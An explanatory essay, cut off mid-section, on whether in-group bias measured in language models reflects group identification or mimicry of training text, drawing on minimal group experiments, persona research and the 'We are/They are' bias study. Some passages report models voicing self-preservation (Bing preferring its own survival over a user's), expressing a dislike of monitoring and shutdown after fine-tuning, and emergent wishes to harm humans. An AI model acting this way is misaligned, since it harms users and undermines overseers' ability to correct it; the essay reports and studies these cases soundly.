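# Group identification versus text mimicry in measured language model biases

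## What are in-group bias, group identification and text mimicry?

In-group bias is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than members of another group, whatever the cause. Social psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century. Researchers now also test for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of what they find resembles the bias seen in people. For example, models complete "We are" more positively than "They are".

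A person who behaves this way may do so out of group identification, a lasting tendency to count a group as part of oneself, which shapes judgement and action across situations. A football supporter's loyalty to a club, for example, affects their arguments, purchases and friendships. For a language model, there is a simpler explanation called text mimicry, in which the model produces biased output because similar text in its training data was biased. The people who wrote that text favour their own groups, so a model that has learned to write like them will probably show the same bias.

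### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris", but after "We are" it is spread over thousands of candidates, including "proud", "late" and "not". The software picks one token, usually at random but favouring likelier ones, then adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times to produce a page of prose.

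The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it has no fixed speaker. If the text is the start of a sermon, it continues the sermon. It uses "we" to mean Arsenal when continuing a post by an Arsenal supporter, and Tottenham when the post is by a Tottenham supporter.

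Most people only use instruction-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further, on sample conversations and on ratings of their answers, until they follow requests and act as assistants. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. The persona is the character the model speaks as, which comes from training or from the prompt. An instruction-tuned model ordinarily speaks as a helpful AI with a product name, but a prompt can make it speak as a Roman senator. It still draws one token at a time, as a base model does. So when "we" appears in the output, the speaker might be the persona, the imagined author of a text that the model is continuing, or conceivably the model itself.

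### The minimal group experiments

In the 1960s, realistic group conflict theory was a leading account of hostility between groups. Muzafer Sherif and others built it partly on field studies at boys' holiday camps. According to the theory, groups fight because they want things that only one of them can have. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues set out to remove every such reason for conflict and see whether people still favoured their own group. Their method, the minimal group design, sorts participants by a meaningless label and measures whether they favour those who share it.

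The participants were boys aged 14 and 15. According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, they guessed how many dots a screen showed, or chose between paintings by Klee and by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in, for example the "overestimators" or the Klee group. They had assigned the groups at random, although each boy's group seemed to follow from his answers. No boy knew who else was in his group.

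Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between two other participants whom he knew only by code number and group. He never awarded anything to himself. The choices pulled different motives apart, as an invented page with three options can illustrate:

| Option | In-group member gets | Out-group member gets | In-group lead | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
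| B | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| C | 18 | 23 | −5 | 41 |

A boy who wants the most for his own group takes C, and so does one who wants to get as much as possible from the experimenters. Pages with other numbers can distinguish these two motives. A fair-minded boy takes B. Only a boy who cares about being ahead takes A, since it gives the member of his own group 8 instead of 18.

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that the two groups' combined total had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money, while profit for their own group had some effect. The gap between the groups had the clearest effect. The boys tried to make it as large as they could, even when this meant giving up other advantages. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report from this and later experiments that fairness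 also strongly influenced the choices.

The effect is robust in some respects. Billig and Tajfel found it again in 1973 when they told participants outright that they had been grouped by chance, which removed the reason to think that fellow overestimators must be alike in some way. In a study by Turner, participants divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous other person, and they kept relatively less for themselves when that person shared their label. But the effect depends on what participants are distributing. Brown (2000), in *Social Identity Theory*, describes experiments in which Mummendey and colleagues replaced the rewards with unpleasant things such as loud noise, and the discrimination almost disappeared. It returned when the experimenters also changed the status and size of the in-group.

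### From favouritism to identity

Psychologists have argued about the cause ever since, and their argument resembles the one about language models. The 1971 paper proposed that the boys were applying a norm, learned in some societies, of siding with one's own group against outsiders. Critics thought the boys simply did what they believed the experimenters expected, since the booklets mentioned groups on every page.

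Tajfel and Turner had two replies. First, participants' own reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the proper way to behave. Very few had any idea what the hypothesis was, and those few did not always act on it. Second, even if a hint from the experimenter were enough, it would still need explaining why a hint about groups so readily leads to competition, rather than to fair division or a joint effort to get as much as possible from the experimenters.

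Their own answer was social identity theory. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they feel they belong to. The theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves, that groups have good or bad connotations that affect this self-image, and that a group's standing depends on comparison with other groups. People will therefore try to make their own group compare well, and if it compares badly, they will try to leave it or improve its position. Money was the only basis for comparison in the booklets, so by this account the boys would take option A because it put their group ahead, even though the sum was smaller.

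The theory applies only when the situation allows a comparison on something that matters to the members, the other group is a relevant rival and, most importantly, the members have made the group part of their self-concept. This last condition matters for language models because everybody classifies them as AIs. According to Tajfel and Turner, being classified by others is not the same as identifying with the group, although in the long run it can become a powerful cause of identification.

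*Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) reviews a stronger rival explanation from Rabbie and colleagues, that participants may favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return. The evidence is mixed. Diehl found in 1990 that the bias persisted when participants heard that the other group was treating them fairly, but Karp and colleagues found in 1993 that it disappeared when they told participants explicitly that their own payout did not depend on anyone else's choices. Many social identity theorists now treat such expectations as one of the cues people use to construct a group in the first place. That may be right, but the disagreement also shows how hard it is to infer a motive from an allocation, even when the participants are human and can answer questions afterwards.

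In 1987 Turner and four colleagues took up the earlier question of when a person thinks as a member of a group at all. Their self-categorization theory, in Hornsey's account, says people can classify themselves at three levels: as human beings, as members of some group of humans, or as individuals. As one level becomes more prominent, the others become less so. People adopt a category when it comes readily to mind and fits the situation, which it does when the differences between categories look large compared with the differences within them. They then see themselves and their fellow members less as individuals and more as interchangeable examples of a typical member, which Turner and colleagues call depersonalization. Depersonalization makes the group's norms a guide to how one ought to think, feel and act.

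All of this depends on context. For example, an Australian's stereotype of Americans changes when Iraq is added to the comparison. People can therefore identify with a group for decades without that identification always being active. A Catholic engineer does not think as a Catholic while she checks the load on a beam, but she still identifies as one on Sunday. A language model whose "we" changes with context may still resemble her, depending on whether anything persists from one context to the next.

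### Measuring identification apart from bias

Psychologists measure group identification separately, with questionnaires, rather than inferring it from favouritism. Leach and colleagues (2008), in *Group-level self-definition and self-investment*, divide identification into five components under the two headings in their title. Self-definition consists of individual self-stereotyping (seeing oneself as similar to the typical member) and in-group homogeneity (seeing members as similar to one another and distinct from outsiders). Self-investment consists of solidarity (a bond with other members), satisfaction (a positive view of the group and of belonging to it) and centrality (how important membership is to the person and how readily it comes to mind).

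Their scale has 14 statements, which respondents rate for agreement. La Barbera and Capone (2016), in *Five Dimensions of European Identity*, gave an Italian version to 195 students, with "Europeans" as the group and statements such as "I feel a bond with Europeans" and "I am glad to be European". On a scale from 1 to 10, satisfaction averaged 6.1 and centrality 4.2, so these students liked being European more than they thought about it. A model that treated all 14 answers as measures of a single quantity fitted the data very poorly. A version for students of French, the *Ingroup Identification Questionnaire Items*, measures centrality by having them rate whether the course is "an important part of how I see myself". A student can agree with that statement about themselves without ever having treated students of other subjects unfairly.

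Strength of group identification and amount of in-group bias are only weakly correlated. Brown reports that the first review, which covered 14 studies, found an overall correlation of +0.08. A later meta-analysis of 15 tests found +0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that under 1% of the variation in bias goes with variation in identification in the first review, and about 5% in the second. The link can be stronger in a real conflict. Among English ferry passengers, some of whom had missed their crossing because of a blockade by French fishermen, national identification was the most consistent predictor of xenophobic attitudes.

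Turner objected that social identity theory had never predicted a simple correlation between identification and favouritism, since favouritism is only one of several ways to maintain a positive identity. Hornsey makes the related point that a devoted member of a group whose norms prize even-handedness may be scrupulously fair to outsiders because of that devotion.

So people can show in-group bias without lasting group identification, or identify with a group without favouring it. The boys in the Bristol experiments favoured a category that existed only for the session. Tajfel and Turner would say that the boys identified with it during that time, but this was not a lasting tendency. Tajfel and Turner also cite older research in which members of subordinate groups, among them French Canadians and New Zealand Maori, often ran down their own group and thought well of the dominant one, though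 they had no doubt about which group was theirs. In the terms of Leach and colleagues, one might call this self-definition with little satisfaction, accompanied by a bias towards the dominant group.

### A predictor with no group of its own

In language models, measured in-group bias could also come from text mimicry, a possibility that the human experiments did not have to consider. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that begin "We are" and 1,000 that begin "They are", and that 60% of the "We are" sentences and 45% of the "They are" sentences are positive. Such a gap is often expressed as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The odds of a positive sentence are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 for "We are" and 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82 for "They are", so the odds ratio is about 1.83.

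Now train a text predictor on this corpus. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to whatever really came next. If it gives a positive ending after "We are" the probability *q*, its average penalty is

L(*q*) = −0.60 ln *q* − 0.40 ln(1 − *q*)

which is smallest at *q* = 0.60, where it comes to 0.673. An even-handed predictor with *q* = 0.50 pays 0.693, and a fiercely partisan one with *q* = 0.90 pays 0.984. The same sum for "They are" has its minimum at 0.45. Training thus pushes the predictor towards the two rates in the corpus and towards nothing else, and a perfect predictor reproduces both, along with the odds ratio of 1.83. It has no group. The "we" in its corpus belongs to a thousand writers, some of whom are each other's "they".

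A second system was trained on a neutral corpus, in which "We are" and "They are" each led to a positive ending 45% of the time. If this system identifies with a group, takes "we" to mean that group, and has an attachment to it that multiplies the odds of a positive ending by 1.83, the odds after "We are" rise from 0.82 to 1.5, or a rate of 60%. The rate after "They are" stays at 45%. A mixture of text mimicry and group identification could also produce the 60% rate. If 52% of the "We are" sentences in the corpus were positive, an attachment that multiplied the odds by about 1.38 would make up the rest.

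A researcher who has only the finished sentences computes 1.83 in all three cases, and collecting a million more sentences would only make the figure more precise. The researcher can correctly call each result in-group bias, because that term doesn't specify a cause. Calling it group identification is a further claim that needs other evidence, either from the corpus or from how the system behaves on tasks other than finishing sentences that begin with "We are".

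## What would each explanation of a biased output predict?

An experimenter who controls the prompt can change one thing at a time and see whether the bias changes. Suppose the experimenter tells a model that it belongs to the Blue team and asks it to divide 100 points between a Blue agent and a Green agent, and the model gives 70 to the Blue agent. There are at least four possible explanations for this split.

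The first explanation is text mimicry. In match reports, war stories and forum posts, people treat their own side better, so 70 for Blue is a likely continuation of such text.

The second explanation is that the model adopts a persona from the prompt. It treats "You belong to the Blue team" as an instruction to play a loyal team member, and it would play a neutral referee just as readily if the prompt described one.

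Norm conformity requires the prompt to also include a record of earlier rounds in which Blue agents gave most of their points to one another. The model then does what members of its team have been doing.

Finally, the model may identify with the group, in which case it would favour the group in other situations too. This is more plausible for a group such as AI systems, to which the model belongs whatever the prompt says, than for a team that the prompt has just assigned it to.

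The table gives the result that each explanation makes likely when the experimenter changes something.

| Change | Text mimicry | Prompted persona | Norm conformity | Group identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt, keeping its meaning | Bias shifts, because the training data treats different phrases differently | Bias stays while the wording still calls for a loyal member | Bias stays while the record is in view | Bias stays |
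| Make favouritism costly | Bias falls about as much as it does in similar human text | Depends on the character: a fanatic pays, an accountant may not | The model pays if it has seen members pay | The model pays up to some price, and a similar price in other tasks |
| Hide the labels but leave other signs of who belongs | Bias mostly disappears | Bias disappears unless the character can still recognise its teammates | Bias follows the record of who favoured whom | Bias stays once the model works out who belongs |
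| Reverse the members' observed behaviour | Bias mostly stays | Bias stays unless the character is a follower | Bias reverses | Bias may weaken but mostly stays |
| Replace the assigned group with a true one | Bias matches the way the training data treats that group | Little change if the prompt asks for the same loyalty | Little change if the record is the same | Bias grows, and appears without an instruction to be loyal |
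| Give a new task in a new conversation | Bias varies with the text typical of the task | Bias disappears with the prompt | Bias disappears with the record | Bias continues in the same direction |

A bias that survives rewording tells us little, since three of the explanations allow for it, but a bias that reverses when "team" becomes "group" is hard to explain by identification. How much a model gives up to favor its group is a good measure of the bias's strength, but it reveals little about the cause, because the model could be imitating the many people in human writing who make sacrifices for their side. Hiding the labels is only a useful test if the model has some other way to tell who belongs, such as the record of past rounds, since otherwise every explanation predicts no bias.

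The best evidence for identification would come from combining the last two changes, using a true group and a series of unrelated tasks, each in a new conversation with no instruction to be loyal. The best test of norm conformity is to reverse the record so that it shows Blue agents giving most of their points to Green.

### How far one result should move the odds

Take norm conformity and group identification alone, and suppose that a researcher starts with even odds between them. The other numbers are also invented. If the model is conforming, it should copy a reversed norm nearly always, though it may sometimes miss the pattern, so the probability of a reversal is 0.9. If it identifies with Blue, a reversal is less likely but possible, say 0.2. The researcher runs the experiment and the favouritism reverses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of identification is now

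(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Had the favouritism stayed as it was, the same rule would have given 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.2 probability assigned to a reversal under identification. If devoted members follow their group's norms, as in Hornsey's point about even-handed groups, a loyal Blue agent might well copy its team's generosity to Green. A researcher who takes this seriously might raise that probability to 0.6, and after the same observation the probability of identification would then be 40%. People who disagree about what identification is can therefore draw different conclusions from the same reversal.

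A second reversal, with Red and Yellow teams, would lower the 18% to about 5% if the two results were independent. The drop would probably be smaller, because any tendency to copy the last few examples in a prompt would affect both results. The calculation also leaves out text mimicry and the prompted persona, so the 82% for norm conformity is its probability when only two explanations are considered.

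### Can a model copy an attitude and also have it?

Text mimicry is a claim about where a bias came from and group identification is a claim about what it does now, so both can be true of the same bias. Someone who began supporting a football club only because her father did may still plan her weekends around it at forty, and the loyalty is then her own. Similarly, a bias could have entered a model through biased text and now affect its choices across many tasks, so tracing it to the training data doesn't by itself refute identification. The table partly avoids this problem because its predictions concern what the bias depends on now.

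Norm conformity and text prediction can also produce the same output. Language models are good at continuing a pattern in their prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. A model whose prompt shows ten Blue agents favouring Green may favour Green because it is continuing that pattern rather than conforming to a norm.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, would attribute nearly all such behaviour to a persona. They consider a chatbot built from a base model, with a hidden prompt that describes a helpful character and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues the dialogue as that character plausibly would. Many characters fit the text so far, and the model doesn't commit to one in advance. Each new sentence rules some of them out.

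They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't choose one, unless it has private notes to write it down in. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object, and if the user regenerates that reply, it sometimes names a different one. By this account, the model has no true voice beneath its characters, and it is "role-play all the way down". When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his, it was playing a character, one of the many humans and fictional machines in the training data that want to survive. The account would also cover a chatbot that said it sided with other AIs.

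Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish kinds of false statement that also applies to bias. If a model is making something up, its answer will vary widely when the user regenerates it. If it has learned a falsehood as fact, the answer will hardly vary. A deceptive character, such as a dishonest car dealer, may be just as consistent within one conversation, but its story changes between conversations because it has to tell each buyer something different. So a model that says it belongs with AIs in one answer and with humanity when the answer is regenerated has no settled group. If its answer stays the same when regenerated but differs between users to match what each seems to want, the model is probably tailoring its answer to please them.

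Their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how further training affects it. They also warn against taking much comfort from the argument. If an agent can send email or move money, a person it cheats loses the money even if the agent was only playing a role.

### When a pattern is enough

Some philosophers would say that a model with a wide and stable enough pattern of behaviour has the attitude. Eric Schwitzgebel develops one such view in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), where he argues that to have an attitude is mainly to match a pattern of dispositions that ordinary people regard as typical of it. Someone who regards their colleagues as a talented group will say so when the subject comes up, feel some pride at being among them, go to them for advice, and be unsurprised when they win prizes. Attitudes are in this respect like personality traits. An extravert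 is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, and no further fact about their brain makes them one.

Schwitzgebel applies the view to machines in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He holds that a system's internal design and causal history don't matter as long as it robustly has the right dispositions. For a language model to have something like the belief that Paris is the capital of France, it should consistently say so when asked, use that fact when it is relevant to another question, rarely contradict it, and keep to it until it gets new evidence. The models he tried in early 2025 did well on Paris but badly on much else. ChatGPT 4.5, for example, was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs.

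By this standard, a model would have most of what it takes to identify with AIs if it favoured them across many tasks and wordings, even when this put it at some disadvantage. It would also have to favour them when nobody had mentioned AIs and humans as groups, for example when choosing which of two sources to trust. The whole tendency could still have come from science fiction. A model that says it favours AIs only when someone asks shows a small part of this pattern.

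Daniel Dennett's intentional stance leads to a similar test. We treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to do given them, and see whether it does. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) use Dennett's view to argue that the characters in chatbot conversations may plausibly have minds. In Dennett's terms, a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than a record of every detail. Mental states are real patterns if attributing them lets us predict behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly.

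The test can also count against attributing an attitude. Keeling and Street describe a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard who follows her everywhere. The bard's devotion predicts much of what happens in the game, but the bard has no mind of his own, because two players pretending is a simpler and more robust explanation than four minds. Keeling and Street think chatbot characters are different, because these characters arise between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other.

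That may be right for a character that lasts through a long conversation, but the Blue team member looks more like the bard. "The model identifies with Blue" correctly predicts that the model will favour Blue. "The model plays whichever team member the prompt describes" predicts this too, and also predicts that the model will favour Green when the prompt says Green.

Many philosophers think that no pattern of behaviour is enough for belief. Representationalists, who include Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that a belief requires an internal representation of its content. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues directly against Schwitzgebel's account. Representationalism need not exclude language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) surveys several theories of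 representation and argues that language models meet key conditions of each.

Schwitzgebel replies to representationalists with an imaginary case. A brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head, but Andi says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall and is surprised when a zookeeper tells her otherwise. It would be strange to insist that she had believed all along that they were six feet tall. One could argue that it would also be strange for a researcher who found "AIs are my group" encoded in a model to insist that the model believed it, if the encoding never affected anything the model did.

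Feeling is harder to account for, because identification seems to involve more of it than a belief about giraffes does. Psychologists' questionnaires include items about feeling a bond with the group and being glad to belong to it. Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, so for him a system that experiences nothing is at best an in-between case. He proposes the term "belief*" for a state that has the behavioural pattern of belief, whether or not it involves experience. Identification* would be the same kind of state for identification. The experiments in the table can test only for identification*, which is also the part that matters for predicting how a model will treat people and other AIs.

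In Tajfel and Turner's account, the self-concept must also include the group. A model can meet this condition only if something counts as its self and lasts long enough to have stable tendencies. The obvious candidate is the character its developers gave it.

### How stable is the default character?

Developers try to make that character stable. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the aim as a base persona that underlies every conversation. It adds that little had been published on character training as of mid-2026.

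In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, propose that a base model learns to simulate a huge range of characters and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished product behaves. This would explain why a model that learns to write insecure code may also start to express a wish to harm humans. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so training a model to write insecure code is evidence that the Assistant is that sort of character.

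The account also bears on which group a model identifies with. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute this to the Assistant being partly modelled on humans. If they are right, an assistant may use "we" for humanity in one answer and for AI systems in the next, and a researcher who collects only one of these uses will miss that the group changes.

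In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a preference even when it wasn't writing in the Assistant's voice. It was given a user's message promising one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. One was a task Claude strongly prefers, such as a simple probability problem, and the other was one it strongly disprefers, such as planning to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue in the user's voice. In this example, it wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Claude also leaned towards the preferred task across 50 variants, while the base model it was made from typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

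This is hard to explain if the Assistant's preferences exist only in the Assistant's lines. One interpretation is that the underlying model has acquired preferences of its own. Some researchers picture it as a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. Another is that the model is still a neutral simulator and the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence decides between them. It would be worth testing group bias the same way, by having the model write the words of a referee or a user and checking whether the same group still benefits.

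Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They averaged the activations for each role, which gave the role a position in a mathematical space. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant sat almost at the sober end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

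Pushing a model's activations along this axis, away from the assistant, could change how it identified itself. When Qwen was told in a prompt that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the push, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

Conversation can also move a model away from its default character. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, though that message depends on what came before. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely tethers a model to its default character.

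A model that is only loosely held to one character has a poor basis for a lasting attachment to a group, at least in these models, which are much smaller than the leading ones. This also makes group identification harder to measure. A long interview about what the model is and where it belongs is the kind of conversation that caused drift, so by the end the researcher may be getting answers from a different character.

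In Qwen and Llama, the second-largest difference between roles ran from "swarm" and "hive" to "teenager" and "amateur". These models therefore seem to represent the difference between a collective and an individual speaker, but the default assistant was not close to either end.

### Weights, conversation or character

Even if a character is perfectly stable, it is unclear what "the model" refers to when someone says that the model identifies with a group. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates, starting with the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. But one set of weights can support characters with opposite preferences. The paper describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it likes a task. With the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing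 a phishing email, but with an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing. If attachment to a group works in the same way, it belongs to the character and changes when the character does.

Character traits also have identifiable directions in a model's activations. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Beckmann and Butlin summarise, found "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait with those when it was prompted to suppress it. They could use these vectors to predict and control the personality changes that training on narrow data produces. Prompting and training therefore seem to act partly through the same mechanisms, which makes the line between a prompted persona and a trained one less sharp than the table suggests.

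Roles still differ in depth. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model in which the experimenters had induced Voldemort more deeply did not. Membership of the Blue team is probably a shallow role, like the assistant's. Training can produce something deeper from very little text. Chua and colleagues (2025), whom Beckmann and Butlin also cite, trained a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious, and it then expressed a dislike of monitoring and shutdown and a desire for autonomy.

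Another candidate is the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have something like beliefs and desires and belong to a thread of conversation, and which are neither the abstract model nor the hardware. To study how a character persists within a thread, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen had come to speak as a conscious being. They edited the stored activations from its earlier replies to make them more like the assistant's, without changing the words of the conversation. They then asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. Their shortlist of candidates has three entries: a single model's processing of one conversation, the stretch of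 a conversation in which one persona is active, and a persona across all the conversations in which it appears.

A model might also have its own view of what it is. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot playing a character that wants to survive could try to protect its servers, all of its running conversations, or only the current one, depending on the character's theory of selfhood. *The Artificial Self*, by Douglas and colleagues (2026), explores different ways models could conceive of their own identity and the consequences for safety.

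The choice of self affects what counts as in-group bias. Suppose one Claude conversation does a favour for another. If the self is the conversation, the two are members of the same group, and the favour is in-group bias. If the self is the character, both conversations are the same Claude, and the favour is closer to self-interest. The choice also limits how long identification can last. A conversation can't have an attachment that outlives it, so a bias that reappears in new conversations, as the last row of the table requires, would have to belong to the character or the weights.

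## How much of the bias comes from the training text?

If text mimicry explains a model's in-group bias, the bias should be about as large as the bias in its training text, and it should change when that text changes. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested both predictions. They collected 2,000 sentences from each of 77 language models, half beginning "We are" and half "They are", and compared how positive the two halves were.

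### From sentences to odds ratios

For 56 of the models, most of them base models, the whole prompt was those two words, and the model continued for up to 50 tokens. The researchers threw out very short sentences and near-duplicates, generally 40% to 70% of the output, and kept going until they had 1,000 usable sentences of each kind.

Chat models needed a different prompt. When GPT-4 received only "We are", it typically apologised and asked the user to finish the message. When the researchers asked for help completing the sentence, they got many variations on being ready to tackle any challenge. So they showed these models a random sentence from a web corpus as context and asked for a new sentence beginning "We are" or "They are". In the preprint, which has the same title, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) counted 56 models, including only those that could continue the two words alone.

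A sentiment classifier, a separate program that judges the tone of a text, labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Ten other ways of scoring the sentences broadly agreed with it. For each model the researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome depend on several factors at once:

log odds of a positive sentence = α + β₁ × in-group + β₂ × variety + β₃ × length

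Here "in-group" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. Variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Hu and colleagues included variety and length, which are rough measures of how well the model writes, so that a difference in quality would not be mistaken for a difference in attitude. They call the odds ratio, *e* raised to the power β₁, in-group solidarity when it is above 1. A matching regression on negative sentences gives out-group hostility, the factor by which "They are" raises the odds of a negative sentence.

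Of the 56 models, 52 showed in-group solidarity and 50 showed out-group hostility, even at a strict significance threshold (p < 0.0004) that corrected for running 112 tests. With the models pooled, the odds ratios were 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. Hu and colleagues describe the first figure as "93% more likely", but the odds are 93% higher, not the probability. By the counts in the preprint, the classifier rated 48% of "We are" sentences positive and 12% negative, compared with 32% positive and 22% negative for "They are" sentences.

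A model can have a high hostility ratio without writing many negative sentences about "them". LLaMA-13B had one of the highest ratios, 7.90, while OPT-66B had 2.01. Yet LLaMA-13B wrote only 141 negative sentences about "them", and OPT-66B wrote 358. LLaMA-13B's ratio is high because it wrote only 20 negative sentences in 1,000 about "us", compared with 219 for OPT-66B. A reader of both sets of sentences would probably call OPT-66B the more hostile model.

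### Is the bias as large as in human text?

For a human baseline, Hu and colleagues took "We are" and "They are" sentences from four large collections of web text used to train models, and filtered and scored them in the same way. The pooled odds ratios were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility (1.69 in the preprint). Solidarity did not differ significantly from the human average in 44 of the 56 models, and hostility did not in 42.

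This is weaker evidence of a match than it sounds, because 2,000 sentences leave a wide margin of error. Mistral-7B's solidarity of 1.94, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.61 to 2.32. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the models and compared them with all the human text, the models were significantly more biased on both measures.

A stricter check compares each model with its own training text. The preprint's tables allow this for two families, Pythia and GPT-2. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on a collection called The Pile, and OpenWebText is a public replica of the text OpenAI used for GPT-2.

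| Source of the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Eight Pythia models | 1.88 to 2.40 | 1.79 to 2.85 |
| OpenWebText | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Four GPT-2 models | 2.16 to 2.53 | 1.80 to 2.45 |

Pythia's solidarity is close to that of its corpus, but every Pythia model is more hostile than The Pile, and GPT-2 exceeds its corpus on both measures. A perfect predictor would have matched the corpus. One likely reason for the gap is that human writers usually introduce "them" before writing "They are", whereas the models were given these words with no preceding text and had to infer what sort of text begins that way. An attachment to some group, beyond what the text taught, seems a less likely cause, because the most hostile Pythia model was the smallest, which has 70 million weights and can barely write a coherent paragraph.

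Further training as an assistant generally reduces the bias. Most chat models had odds ratios below 2, and GPT-4's were 1.04 and 1.00, which is no measurable bias. Hu and colleagues compared related models and found that training on instructions lowered hostility but not solidarity, while training on human preferences lowered both. However, the preference-tuned models also received the longer prompt with a context sentence, which can change the results. The solidarity odds ratio of text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, fell from 2.61 with the bare prompt to 1.29 with the longer one, while that of Google's text-bison rose from 0.96 to 1.54. Some of the apparent benefit of preference training may therefore come from the longer prompt.

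### Whose "we" is it?

In the study, the base model BLOOM produced a sentence beginning "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience this has caused to you", and GPT-2 produced one introducing "a group of talented young people". The first "we" is apparently a customer service department and the second is the young people themselves, so neither includes a language model. Much web text that begins "We are" comes from organisations describing themselves. When a company calls itself a leading provider of garden furniture, it is advertising, and the description need not reflect any attitude towards other companies.

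Differences in subject matter account for some of the bias, but far from all of it. Hu and colleagues sorted the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and found that "We are" and "They are" sentences tended to be about different things. When they added topic to the regression, 44 of the 51 models still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility.

They also gave the smallest GPT-2 prompts that named the group, such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are". The other groups were men, US Republicans, US Democrats and Cambridge students. The odds ratios were similar to those for the bare prompt. A model that identified with one of these groups should have favoured it more than the others, and it could not have been loyal to both US parties at once. GPT-2 favoured whichever group the prompt put in the speaker's place. Text mimicry predicts this result, which is the best evidence for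 mimicry in this part of the study, though it comes from one small, old model.

Chat models did produce sentences in which "we" might include the model, such as "We are here to assist you with any questions or tasks you may have." The speaker in these sentences is the assistant, but the researchers found them too repetitive to use. They fixed this by adding a random context sentence, which also made the model write as whoever might have written the web page instead of as the assistant. GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.04 therefore reflects how GPT-4 writes web text and gives little information about how the assistant regards AI systems and people.

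### Changing the text

The similarity between models and corpora is only a correlation. To test whether text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues needed to change the text. Training many models from scratch on unbiased text would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned existing ones (trained them a little further) on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. They made a Republican and a Democratic version of each of 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families.

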